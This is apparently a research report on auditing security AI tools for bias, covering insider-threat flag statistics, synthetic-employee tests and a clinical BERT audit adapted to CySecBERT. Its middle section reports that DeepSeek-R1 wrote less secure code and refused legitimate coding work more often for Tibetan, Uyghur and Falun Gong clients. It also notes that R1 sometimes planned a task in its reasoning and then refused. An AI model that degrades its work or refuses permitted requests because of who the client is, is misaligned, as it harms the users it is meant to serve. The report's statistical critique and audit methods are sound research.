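The categories could be gender and nationality, or job types and contractors. The threshold is also missing, which matters because a small number of detections would nearly always pass if Google looks only for statistically significant differences.

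Comparing a group's share of the flags with its share of the workforce is a sensible check. Because nearly all flags are false alarms, a group's share of the flags is close to its share of the false alarms, so the check can reveal a gap in error rates even if nobody knows how many real attackers each group contains. It can mislead when groups do different jobs. Suppose a nationality makes up 10 per cent of all staff but 30 per cent of hardware engineers, and hardware engineers attract more flags than other staff. The auditor should compare those engineers with other hardware engineers, but also with the whole workforce, because the same people are investigated whatever the reason for the difference.

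Facade's very low false positive rate does not rule out uneven flagging either. In a trial, 15 volunteers at Google posed as attackers. Facade found three or four of them when analysts examined ten people a day, less than 0.01 per cent of the workforce. But ten a day is 3,650 investigations a year. If a group made up 10 per cent of a company of 100,000 and received 20 per cent of the flags, 7.3 per cent of its members would be investigated each year, compared with 3.2 per cent of everyone else, assuming nobody was investigated twice.

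### Language models tested on invented employees

Companies rarely share real logs, so researchers mostly test language models on synthetic data. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) reports that Audit-LLM, a system of cooperating language-model agents, reached 93 to 96 per cent accuracy on three standard test sets. Two of these were versions of CERT, a widely used collection of logs from an imaginary company. Kantchelian and colleagues criticise CERT because its creators generated innocent behaviour by random sampling, which makes that behaviour far more predictable than in a real company. False alarm rates measured on CERT may therefore be too low.

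False alarm rates vary widely in other synthetic tests. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025) had Claude Sonnet 3.7 write 381 harmless log entries and four threatening ones. Claude then wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of the harmless entries, and GPT-4o flagged about 45 per cent. Alghamdi and colleagues used a version of CERT with 2,000 users but took all their examples, even those of innocent activity, from the 99 malicious users. Their results cannot be used to estimate how often the system would flag an innocent person.

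*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulated 51 days at a company with three problem employees and tested ten models. Before the three began to misbehave, most models flagged one of 48 innocent employees, but Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39. Later in the simulation, an attacker phoned an employee called Chris and then logged in to his account. All ten models connected the call to the login, but eight still treated Chris as a suspect.

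These experiments used general models, not security models, and none appears to include a breakdown of false alarms by nationality, religion, gender or working pattern. Microsoft says that its product teams evaluated its security agents and that testers tried to attack the agents, but it does not seem to have published a comparison of results across groups of employees.

Invented employees cannot fill this gap, because their author decides how they behave. In Flynt's simulation, ordinary employees sign in each morning and sometimes again around midday. The disgruntled employee also signs in between 6 and 7 a.m. or between 7 and 9 p.m. All ten models cited unusual hours as evidence against the two guilty employees they were looking for, and never against an innocent one. But nobody in the simulation was described as fasting, caring for a child or phoning a parent in Manila, any of which could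 explain unusual hours. If the author had given Muslim employees different hours, the test would have measured the author's guess about the hours Muslims work.

Synthetic data can still show how a model reacts to a particular detail. An auditor could give an innocent employee a month of pre-dawn logins and see whether the models flag that employee. An auditor could also rename Tasha, the disgruntled employee, and run the test again. Flynt set the models to give the same answer to the same input, so a different verdict would be due to the name. Neither test would show how many real employees are affected.

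### How many flags a comparison needs

If a group makes up 10 per cent of staff and receives 20 per cent of the flags, its members are 2.25 times as likely as other employees to be flagged. Whether this is evidence of a problem depends heavily on the number of flags.

Of ten flags, two have fallen on the group. If the system treated everyone alike, each flag would have a 10 per cent chance of falling on the group. The chance of none doing so would be 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9 per cent, and the chance of exactly one would be 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 38.7 per cent. That leaves a chance of about 26 per cent for two or more. The same calculation for larger numbers of flags gives the following results.

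| Flags in total | Flags on the group | Chance of at least this many without any bias |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 26% |
| 20 | 4 | 13% |
| 40 | 8 | 4% |
| 100 | 20 | 0.2% |

An auditor can also miss a real problem if the sample is small. Suppose the system sends the group 20 per cent of the flags in the long run, and the auditor reports only results that would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. With 100 flags, the auditor would detect the problem about 87 per cent of the time. With ten flags, the auditor would detect it about 12 per cent of the time, so finding no significant difference would be very weak evidence that there is no problem.

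The calculation assumes that the flags are independent, but Kantchelian and colleagues found that an employee who ranks high one day tends to rank high the next. An auditor should therefore count flagged employees rather than alerts. An auditor who compares twenty groups should also expect about one to show a difference that is significant at the 5 per cent level by chance.

Auditors therefore have to pool rare flags over time. At ten investigations a day, Google would have 100 in ten days, but a company that flags one person a month would need more than eight years. By then it would probably have replaced the software, and it may not be valid to count flags from different versions together. A vendor could combine results from many customers that use the same version. An auditor could also compare the scores of all employees, which provides far more data, but groups with similar average scores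 can still differ in how many of their members get the very high scores that lead to investigations.

Counterfactual tests don't require waiting for more flags, because an auditor can make as many altered copies of an alert as needed. They would suit a small company best. But they don't show how often members of a group actually travel to a flagged country, so a company with enough flags should use both methods.

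### Checking without knowing who belongs to which group

Comparing groups of employees requires knowing who belongs to each group. Security teams rarely hold data on religion or ethnicity, and there are good reasons for them not to. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) describes how H&M managers in Nuremberg kept notes on employees' health and family problems, which were accidentally exposed on a shared drive. A German regulator fined the company about €35 million. Laws in many countries also restrict the use of such data.

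INSA recommends masking employees' names until an analyst has made a first decision about an alert, and Microsoft replaces usernames with pseudonyms by default. This can stop an analyst from reacting to a foreign name, but it also keeps the analyst from noticing if most of the people under investigation come from the same country.

One solution is for personnel staff to hold background data that employees give voluntarily. The security team sends them a list of flagged employees, and they send back only the totals for each group. But people who fear suspicion may not answer. For example, a company of 10,000 might flag 100 employees, 20 of them from a group of 1,000. If 60 per cent of the group and 90 per cent of everyone else disclose their background, but only six of the 20 flagged members do, the group appears to make up 6.9 per cent of staff and 7.7 per cent of flags. Its true shares are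 10 and 20 per cent, so a twofold over-representation has almost disappeared from the data. Personnel records may also omit contractors.

An independent checker could match the two lists instead, so that neither the security team nor the personnel department sees both. Employees might trust an outsider more, but someone would still have to collect the group data, and the outsider would have to handle confidential security records. Google keeps even its number of contractors secret, so such a company would probably not let the checker publish much. Totals can also expose individuals. If a small group's count of flagged employees rises from three to four in the week a colleague disappears from the office, other employees can guess why.

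The remaining option is to infer group membership from names or other records. This needs no survey, but the errors tend to make disparities look smaller. In the same company, suppose a program recognises 80 per cent of the group and wrongly assigns 10 per cent of everyone else to it. It would label 1,700 employees as members, and they would have 24 of the 100 flags. With 17 per cent of staff and 24 per cent of flags, the group would appear over-represented by a factor of about 1.4, when the true factor is 2. Names also reveal little about disability, sexuality or how strictly somebody observes a religion. The company would also now hold a list of guesses about its employees' ethnicity or faith, which could do harm if it leaked or if the security team began to use it.

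## DeepSeek-R1 and insecure code when a prompt names a persecuted group

A test of written instructions doesn't need the personnel records that a comparison of real employees does, because the tester can invent the people. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes such a test of DeepSeek-R1, a general model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 wrote insecure code more often when its instructions mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

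### How the test worked

CrowdStrike, an American security company, wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas, including databases, web development and cryptography. It varied only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any request. The basic version described R1 as a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a type of client, a place or group, or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". These additions were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should not have affected the security of the code.

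A model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce secure code on one run and insecure code on another. CrowdStrike therefore sent each of the 50 tasks five times with each of 121 system prompts, or 30,250 prompts per model. This gave 250 answers per system prompt from each model. The researchers ran the downloadable model because DeepSeek's app and online service might have added their own filters.

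A second language model scored every answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check these scores, a CrowdStrike analyst scored 85 randomly chosen answers on the same scale. The second model identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy and an F1 of 0.89.

That is a decent result, but only 85 answers were checked, so at least 36 of the 121 settings had none checked. The check therefore can't show whether the scoring was equally accurate for every group. Accuracy could differ because code written for a Uyghur association may contain the word "Uyghur" in a page title or comment, and the scoring model could have biases too. Removing such words before scoring would deal with the problem, but CrowdStrike does not mention doing this.

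### What R1 did

CrowdStrike published few of its rates. The Tom's Hardware article *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* gives two more, which CrowdStrike had shared earlier with the Washington Post.

| Client named in the system prompt | Share of code with vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| An industrial control system (earlier figure) | 22.8% |
| An industrial control system based in Tibet | 27.2% |
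| An industrial control system for Islamic State (earlier figure) | 42.1% |

CrowdStrike describes the rise from the 19 per cent baseline to the Tibet setting as almost 50 per cent, but it is 8.2 percentage points, or about 43 per cent. The comparison also changes both the type of client and the place. If the earlier figure is comparable, mentioning an industrial control system, which runs equipment such as pumps or power stations, accounts for 3.8 of those points, and adding Tibet accounts for the other 4.4.

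A prompt that mentions Tibet doesn't necessarily refer to Tibetans, since a client there could be a Chinese state company. The words "run by Uyghurs" would test bias against a people more directly. CrowdStrike says that mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong also made the code significantly less secure, but does not give the rates.

The refusals are stronger evidence of unequal treatment than the insecure code, because counting them doesn't require a judgement about code security. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. That rate is too high to be due to chance if R1 rarely refuses other clients. Sometimes R1 produced a detailed plan in its reasoning, the text it generates before its answer, and then replied only that it couldn't help.

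Refusals alone would leave Falun Gong with much less usable code. Suppose R1 refuses 45 of 100 requests and writes code of its usual quality for the other 55. About 45 requests would then produce code without a serious flaw, compared with 81 for a client R1 never refused.

CrowdStrike also describes a longer request for an app. According to The Hacker News, the app was meant to let members of a local Uyghur community sign in and meet each other, and to let an administrator view all users. R1 wrote a working app with a sign-up form and an administrator's page but never added a check on who was logged in, so anyone could open that page and read the members' details. For people whom a government is trying to identify, that could be far more dangerous than an app that doesn't work.

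CrowdStrike repeated the request for the Uyghur association several times and found severe flaws every time. When it asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much less serious. This is one pair of examples, and the number of runs was not published. A fan club also differs from a Uyghur association in more than ethnicity, so an app for a Greek or Danish community group would have been a closer match.

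### The problem with 121 settings

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Lawfare), suspects that CrowdStrike may have picked out its worst results. He asks why CrowdStrike reported a rate for an industrial control system in Tibet but none for Tibet in general, Taiwan or Hong Kong, and assumes those rates were lower.

Choosing a result after seeing all of them makes chance differences look meaningful. If the client made no difference, comparing 120 settings with the baseline would still produce about six results significant at the 5 per cent level. The probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹²⁰, or 99.8 per cent, if the comparisons were independent.

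The Tibet figure is weak evidence given so many comparisons. A rate of 27.2 per cent is 68 of 250 answers, and 19 per cent is about 48. A rough test gives a 3 per cent probability of a gap that large arising by chance, which would be significant if CrowdStrike had planned only that comparison. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of comparisons, so with 120 comparisons the probability would have to be below 0.04 per cent. The gap between the Tibet figure and the earlier figure for an industrial control system outside Tibet has about a 26 per cent probability of arising by chance, so it would not be significant even without a correction.

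Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, show how much a statistical correction can change the results. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,055 programming problems, with 18 different descriptions of the developer it was helping that varied nationality, gender and experience. Eight descriptions appeared to reduce the share of correct programs significantly, but after correction only one did. When the prompt described a junior non-binary developer from India, 64.0 per cent of programs were correct, compared with 67.6 per cent when it didn't describe anyone.

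CrowdStrike's broader finding may still be right. The company says that several settings differed significantly from the baseline, though it does not publish the tests or say whether it corrected them for multiple comparisons. It also had a reason to expect trouble with Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong before it started, so a fair analysis could treat those as a few planned comparisons. If ten settings mentioned Tibet, CrowdStrike could also combine them and compare 2,500 answers with 2,500 for the same clients elsewhere. A four-point gap would then be very unlikely to arise by chance.

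A smaller test could have given a clearer answer. Running each of the 50 tasks 12 times for a baseline and for four groups chosen in advance would produce 3,000 answers, a tenth of CrowdStrike's total. After correcting for four comparisons, this test would detect a rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent about 80 per cent of the time.

The test would also need harmless additions, such as "based in Denmark", because any change of wording can affect code. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that ten models all wrote more vulnerable code as prompts became less well formed. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, all 18 descriptions lowered Gemini's score at least slightly, which suggests that adding any personal description may have had an effect. The United States was the only place on CrowdStrike's list without an obvious political sensitivity in China, but it is a poor control because models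 have probably learned from a lot of American code.

### Why R1 might write worse code for some groups

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the result, but suggests that political training had an unintended effect. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values". If DeepSeek trained R1 to comply, R1 may have learned to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things, and this may then have affected its code. CrowdStrike likens this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly elsewhere. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not deliberately teach R1 to write insecure code.

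Tom's Hardware reports other possible explanations, including sabotage and a shortage of training material about places like Tibet. A shortage should also produce less secure code for clients in Bhutan, a small country that is not a banned topic in China. If code for Bhutan were as secure as code for Denmark, but code for Tibet were less secure, a shortage would be a less likely explanation.

Comparing models before and after training would be more informative. CrowdStrike found that a smaller version of R1, which DeepSeek made by training an existing Llama model on R1's answers, often had even stronger biases. Researchers could run the test on both the original Llama model and the smaller R1. If only the smaller R1 wrote worse code for Uyghurs, it must have picked up the bias from R1's answers. Testing the political explanation would require versions of R1 from before and after any political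 training, or a way to remove that training's effects.

Hirundo, a company that sells modified AI models, tried to remove the Chinese government's positions from a different Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, reports that Hirundo had the model build the same web service many times for different clients, then attacked the finished services rather than relying on another model's opinion of the code. For a Hong Kong democracy group, nearly half of the services let any user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third for neutral clients. After Hirundo trained the model to drop the government's positions, the gap was no longer significant.

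This supports CrowdStrike's explanation, but the retraining may also have changed other things. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) points out that the result concerns one task, which Hirundo chose because it had shown the clearest gap among eleven. In another comparison, the modified model still wrote significantly less secure code for an American defence contractor than for a neutral client.

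### Attempts to repeat the result

One attempt to reproduce CrowdStrike's finding on R1 failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a researcher posting as gersonkroiz tested two of the politically sensitive settings and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and saw no noticeable difference.

The failed replication is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With only 100 answers per setting, the experiment would have detected a rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent less than a third of the time. Its scoring was also very different from CrowdStrike's, and rated 85 per cent of R1's code as vulnerable even in the control setting, which left little room for an increase. gersonkroiz warns that the team had no security background and that CrowdStrike had left out many details needed to replicate its method.

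Results may also depend on which version of R1 a researcher uses. In a comparison of written answers rather than code, *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1 answered questions on sensitive Chinese topics differently from other models, but that a version hosted by Amazon did not.

*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, tested newer models with a nearly identical system prompt. Its main comparison concerned the US government rather than a persecuted group. When the client was a US federal agency, the vulnerability score rose by 130 per cent for Qwen3-Coder, 20 per cent for MiniMax M2.5 and 5 per cent for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It did not change for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18 per cent for the American model, Claude Opus 4.6.

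Booz Allen also included Tibetan, Uyghur and Falun Gong clients, along with neutral ones such as a restaurant and a football fan club, but published no vulnerability rates for any of them. It scored 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs and attributed the rest to refusals. If models refused some clients or tasks more than others, the remaining code may not be comparable.

Research on Western models has not found a consistent security gap between groups. Gupta and colleagues found no systematic pattern in security flaws for Gemini or for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. *Identity or Prompt Noise?* (Eren, Barron and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30.7 million programs by seven general models told to act as people from different countries, among other identities. Country produced the largest raw differences in 12 of 14 comparisons, but randomly shuffling the country labels typically produced differences just as large,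 so most of them were noise. The study did not measure security, and neither study tested persecuted groups as clients. CrowdStrike tested Western models on its own settings but published only their baseline rates and their willingness to write code for Falun Gong.

As of December 2026, DeepSeek does not appear to have replied publicly to CrowdStrike. All three companies that reported a gap had a commercial interest in the subject. CrowdStrike sells security products, Hirundo offers the modified model, and Booz Allen sells AI evaluation. Booz Allen also recommends banning Chinese models from US government work. The companies' measurements may still be right, but their interests are a good reason to want the full results for every setting, which CrowdStrike has not released.

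### Using the same design on security tools

R1 was writing ordinary software in these tests, so the results don't show that a security model would treat Uyghurs or Tibetans worse. The tests do offer a way to look for unequal technical help without collecting data on anyone's religion or ethnicity. An auditor could ask Foundation-Sec-8B how to protect the website of a mosque, a church or a chess club, then have security staff rate the advice without knowing who it was for. This method also works on closed models, unlike masked-word templates.

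Such a test can't measure how often a client's identity reaches the model in real work. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that Booz Allen's prompts contained political or institutional keywords that a real government user would be unlikely to type. Another researcher, Lennart Heim, replied in effect that users may not have to type them. A coding agent reads existing files automatically, and the licence notice at the top of a file often names the organisation that owns it.

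## A clinical language model that was audited, and how to repeat the audit on security text

CrowdStrike judged DeepSeek-R1 by the code it wrote. Researchers who have a model's weights can also measure the associations inside it and compare them with those it had before further training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues did this in *Hurtful Words* (2020) for a model trained on hospital notes, then checked whether it made more mistakes about some groups of patients. The audit is old, but the model was an encoder of the same family as CySecBERT, so a security team could repeat almost every step.

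### The hospital model

Zhang and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a research collection of about two million notes on intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. They started from SciBERT, an encoder trained on scientific papers, and trained it further on the notes, using four graphics processors. They then checked the resulting model for differences by gender, language, ethnicity and type of health insurance.

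SciBERT had at least one worrying association before it was trained on any notes. The researchers gave it a sentence about a patient who "became belligerent and violent" and had it predict where staff sent the patient. It predicted "hospital" when the sentence called the patient white or Caucasian, and "prison" when it called the patient black, African or African American. The example may be hand-picked, but it is evidence against the idea that a model trained on scholarly text will be free of prejudice.

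### The association score

To measure such links systematically, the researchers used a score from Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*. It compares the probability of a group word in a sentence with its probability when the trait word is hidden too:

association = log(P(group word, trait shown) / P(group word, trait hidden))

The bias score is the association for one group minus the association for another. The following probabilities are invented.

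| | "Russian" | "Danish" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the first blank of "The ___ contractor is a threat" | 0.012 | 0.0006 |
| Probability in the first blank of "The ___ contractor is a ___" | 0.004 | 0.0005 |
| First probability divided by second | 3 | 1.2 |
| Association (natural logarithm) | 1.10 | 0.18 |

The bias score is 1.10 − 0.18, or 0.92. In the first sentence "Russian" is 20 times as probable as "Danish", which looks alarming. But it is already eight times as probable when "threat" is hidden, perhaps because "Russian" is the more common word. Showing "threat" multiplies the gap by 2.5, and the logarithm of 2.5 is 0.92. A score of zero would mean that "threat" raised both probabilities by the same factor. (The score that Choenni and colleagues used for news articles works the other way round, predicting the trait from the group.)

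Zhang and colleagues applied the score to words for men and women in sentences on eight topics. One example is "this is a 50 yo [man or woman] with a hx of heroin addiction", where "hx" is short for history. They adapted the sentences from real notes and included the different abbreviations doctors use. SciBERT showed a significant gender difference for two of the eight topics before further training on hospital notes, and for seven afterward.

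The researchers used 10,800 templates for hypertension (high blood pressure), many of them near-copies, so statistical significance is easy to reach and the size of the change is more informative. SciBERT's average associations with hypertension were 0.41 for men and 0.44 for women. After training on the notes, they were 0.44 for men and −0.40 for women. Mentioning hypertension now increased the probability of a male word relative to a female word by a factor of about 2.3.

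The male majority in the notes can't fully explain the shift, although the researchers attribute it to that. In their largest test set, men made up about 56 per cent of all patients and about 56 per cent of those with hypertension, so the diagnosis was almost useless for predicting a patient's sex. Most patients with a mental illness were women, yet the model linked mental illness more strongly with men. Counting words in a security corpus would therefore not be enough to predict what a model had learned from it.

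### Errors on 57 medical tasks

Zhang and colleagues next trained classifiers on top of the model for 57 tasks, such as predicting death in hospital or recognising pneumonia from a patient's notes. For each task they compared three rates between groups: how often the classifier predicted the condition, what share of real cases it found (recall), and what share of healthy patients it correctly cleared. They gave most weight to recall because a missed illness is usually worse than a false alarm.

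Because 57 tests per comparison would produce about three significant results by chance, the appendix repeats the counts after a statistical correction.

| Comparison | Tasks with a significant recall gap | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 13 | 6 |
| English speakers and others | 7 | 1 |
| Hispanic patients and the group furthest from them | 7 | 7 |
| Black patients and the group furthest from them | 5 | 2 |
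| White patients and the group furthest from them | 4 | 0 |
| Medicare patients and the group furthest from them | 33 | 35 |

The most convincing ethnicity result is for Hispanic patients. All seven gaps remained after the correction, and in all seven the classifier missed more of their illnesses. The insurance gaps are larger but harder to interpret, because Medicare mainly covers people over 65, whose illnesses differ from those of younger patients. Before correction, five of the seven language gaps unexpectedly favoured patients who did not speak English.

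The appendix also contains errors. A correction of this kind cannot add significant results, yet the Medicare count rises from 33 to 35. Before the correction, eight of the 13 gender gaps favoured men, but the corrected table puts the share at 30 per cent, which is impossible for a whole number out of six. The gender gaps may be real, but it is uncertain which sex they favoured.

Finally, the researchers tried to remove information about gender from the model. During further training, they used a second network to predict the patient's gender from the model's internal numbers, and adjusted the model to make those predictions fail. The number of tasks with a gender gap in recall fell from 13 to nine, and the counts for the other two rates did not change. A new classifier could still recover gender from the adjusted model, scoring 0.87, compared with 0.92 before, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing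 and 1 is perfect. When the researchers did the same for language, the number of recall gaps that remained after correction rose from one to five.

### Clinical audits in 2026

Most recent clinical audits test what a model decides. The most useful one for security is *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, because it compares a fine-tuned model with the model it was fine-tuned from. The researchers took 352 records of children arriving at an emergency department, added one line about the patient or the circumstances, and checked whether the model changed its urgency rating on a five-point scale. They instructed the models to ignore such details. The original model's decisions depended more on these irrelevant details than the fine-tuned model's did.

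The researchers also added details that should affect the rating, to check that the fine-tuned model was not ignoring every added line. When they added that the child was having a seizure, the fine-tuned model gave a more urgent rating in every case, and the model it was fine-tuned from did so in 86 per cent. An auditor of a security model could add "the attachment installs ransomware" to a harmless report and check that the model raises the report's priority.

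The audit also shows why an auditor should compare groups with each other as well as with an unlabelled case. Adding a line saying that the patient spoke English changed the parent model's rating in 19.0 per cent of cases, and adding one saying that the patient needed an interpreter changed it in 25.9 per cent. Most of the effect therefore came from adding any line about language. However, the interpreter line mostly made ratings more urgent, while the English line mostly made them less urgent.

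In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (November 2026), Young and Matthews reported little evidence of bias. They gave 17 models descriptions of patients in pain and varied only race and sex, either stating them or implying them with a name. The first of their two studies used two names per group, so that a quirk of one name would not be mistaken for an effect of race. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the larger second study was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and pain ratings differed by at most one point on a ten-point scale.

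The evidence on treatment was weaker, since the first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. The choice of model and settings affected the answers far more than the patient did. The same white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6 to 93 per cent of answers, depending on the model and settings.

Other audits have found clear differences. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Omar and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups. The two audits don't contradict each other, because they tested different models, groups and decisions. But finding no racial bias in a model's decisions about pain does not show that it treats gay patients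 fairly in psychiatry. Similarly, an audit that found no bias in how a model handles phishing would not show that it ranks incident reports fairly.

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) used the older method of measuring associations and compared the results with the training text. ClinicalBERT is another encoder trained on the Boston notes. The word "refused" was about twice as frequent in notes about Black patients as in notes about White patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for White men. Of 32 significant differences, 21 went in the opposite direction from the text, and Soetan concluded that the model mostly generates its own bias.

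That conclusion needs better evidence. Soetan's tables list only 17 significant differences, not 32. The word rates for Hispanic patients are all multiples of about 4.17 per 10,000, which suggests they come from a sample of about 2,400 words. In a sample that small, one more use of "agitated" would double its rate. Comparing a model with its training text is still a good idea, but an auditor should publish the raw counts.

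### The same audit on CySecBERT

CySecBERT suits this kind of audit because the model, its training data and its base model, BERT, are all public. The following steps adapt the hospital audit, with some additions from the later audits.

The auditor first searches the training text for group words, such as nationalities, religions and words for men and women, and counts the words that appear near them. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?*, used a suitable measure called pointwise mutual information:

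PMI(word, group) = log(P(word and group together) / (P(word) × P(group)))

Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of lift, the ratio that Google's Facade uses to score access to documents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "refugees" appears in 100 of every million ten-word stretches of text, and "threat" in 20,000. If the two words were unrelated, they would appear together in about two stretches per million. If they actually appear together in ten, the lift is 5. If the lift for "students" and "threat" is 1.25, the lift for "refugees" is four times as high. Comparing two groups matters because CySecBERT's tweets came from a search for words like "threat", which inflates the count for every group.

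Someone then has to read a sample of the sentences, because a program can't easily distinguish "Chinese hackers" in a report about a state intelligence service from an insult to Chinese people. A classifier can help with a large corpus. *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026) recommends training one on labelled examples for the similar task of finding biased language in clinical notes. The paper also tests its models on notes from a different hospital system, because such language varies between places. A security auditor should similarly check tweets, blogs and papers separately.

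The second step is to turn real alerts and reports into templates, such as "The ___ contractor copied the files before leaving and is a suspect". The trait words should cover both suspicion, such as "suspect" and "scammer", and ability. Two could come from the title of *Skilled or Gullible?*, a 2023 study of gender stereotypes in computer security by Wei and colleagues, which is cited in *GenderCARE* (2024), a framework for measuring gender bias. Adding favourable words like "careful" helps separate hostility from a general tendency to mention one group. Kurita and colleagues found that BERT linked about 80 per cent of positive traits more strongly with "he" than "she", but also 79 per cent of negative ones. *Mind Your Bias* (2022) describes a version of the score that subtracts the result for an opposite trait.

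Small details of language can spoil a template. The version of BERT that CySecBERT is built on lowercases all text, so it can't distinguish "Polish" from "polish". The template "A ___ contractor" favours "Russian" over "Indian" because "Indian" needs "an". Group words that the model splits into several pieces also need different handling from those it keeps whole.

The third step is to run the templates through CySecBERT and BERT and compare the scores. Each model computes the probabilities of all the group words for a blank at once, so 100 templates with 20 trait words each require 2,100 sentences per model, including 100 with the trait hidden. An ordinary laptop could process them in minutes. If BERT scored 0.41 in the invented example about contractors and CySecBERT scored 0.92, further training would have added 0.51.

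Part of that increase could have other causes. SciBERT had seen few sentences in doctors' shorthand, and BERT has seen few written like security alerts, so the auditor should also test everyday sentences. Random variation between training runs also matters, as Yahia and colleagues found for general models. A thorough auditor would repeat CySecBERT's training several times and train another copy of BERT on the same amount of ordinary text, to separate the effect of security text from that of extra training.

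Next, the auditor fine-tunes both models on a real task, such as deciding which incident reports need attention today. Both models should learn from the same labelled reports, and each should be trained several times. The auditor should check the labels before training. Zhang and colleagues treated hospital billing codes as the truth about who had which illness, but acknowledged that the codes could contain errors or biases. Security labels may be wrong too, for example because an analyst closed an old report as harmless too quickly.

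The last step is to compare groups on the errors that matter most for the task, such as missed cases when the model ranks reports from possible victims, or false alarms when it decides which employees to investigate. If the organisation doesn't know who belongs to which group, the auditor can change the group in copies of the same report, as CrowdStrike did with its prompts. The auditor should also run some reports twice unchanged. Young and Matthews cite work by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which six clinical models changed their decision between 2.5 and 23.7 per cent of the time when given the same prompt again. If a model changes its decision in 10 per cent of such repeats, changing it in 10 per cent of tests with a new nationality is not evidence of bias.

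The times below are rough estimates for a first audit in one language.

| Step | Access needed | Labour | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the text | The training data | One or two weeks, mostly reading | Programming; knowledge of security and of the groups concerned |
| Build templates | Real alerts and reports, with identities removed | About two weeks | Security analysts; fluent speakers who know the stereotypes |
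| Compare with the parent | The weights of both models | A day or two, or several weeks with repeated training | Machine learning |
| Fine-tune both models | Reliably labelled reports from a real organisation | One to three months, mostly labelling | Machine learning; experienced analysts |
| Compare errors | Group data, or permission to alter copies of reports | Two to four weeks, longer if flags are rare | Statistics; data protection law |

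Outside researchers could do the first three steps on CySecBERT without a company's help, using published incident reports in place of private alerts. The last two steps need a partner with real data. Models that predict the next word, such as Foundation-Sec-8B, can't fill a blank mid-sentence the way CySecBERT does, so the auditor would compare the probabilities of whole sentences that differ only in the group they mention.

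### When the scores mislead

Researchers have good reasons to distrust bias scores. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2022) lists studies that found existing measures brittle, contradictory, unreliable or invalid. It cites Seshadri and colleagues (2022) for unreliable results and Blodgett and colleagues (2021) for measures that do not capture what they are supposed to.

Audit results depend on how the researcher asks. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) tested which pronouns four general models chose for people in different occupations. The prompt format, such as filling a blank or finishing a sentence, affected the results more than the choice of model. Young and Matthews describe a study by Tonneau and colleagues, with 14.8 million prompts, in which different ways of signalling the same group led to conclusions that differed in size and even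 direction. A security auditor who tests only the phrase "Nigerian employee" could therefore get a different answer from one who uses Nigerian names.

Test sentences can also be faulty. Kurita and colleagues found that inserting the words from a standard test often produced ungrammatical sentences, which lowered the probabilities, so they replaced many of the group words. Only five of the test's African American names were in BERT's vocabulary. One template in Soetan's audit reads "was ___ to verbal stimuli", which makes little sense with most of the audit's behaviour words, such as "agitated" or "difficult". A model's preference between two nonsensical sentences is weak evidence of bias in how it describes patients or employees.

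The most serious problem for security is that an association inside a model may not affect its decisions. Kurita and colleagues tested this on a task in which BERT had to work out whom a pronoun referred to. The correlation between the bias score of a text's topic and the model's tendency to leave "she" unmatched was 0.207, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That is too large to be chance in a data set of this size, but far too small to predict how the model will handle a particular text. Bommasani and Liang found that GPT-2's internal representations exaggerated biases in its training data, but the text it wrote did not.

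The same model can favour a group in one decision and disadvantage it in another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the general models tested as hiring managers rated women as more qualified and more hirable than men, but recommended paying them less. An auditor who looked only at hiring would have concluded that the models favoured women. Similarly, a security model could rank alerts about foreign staff no higher than other alerts and still recommend harsher action on them.

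Association scores are still worth calculating because they take little work and can suggest which groups and traits to include in the more laborious tests. But a low score is not a good reason to skip those tests.

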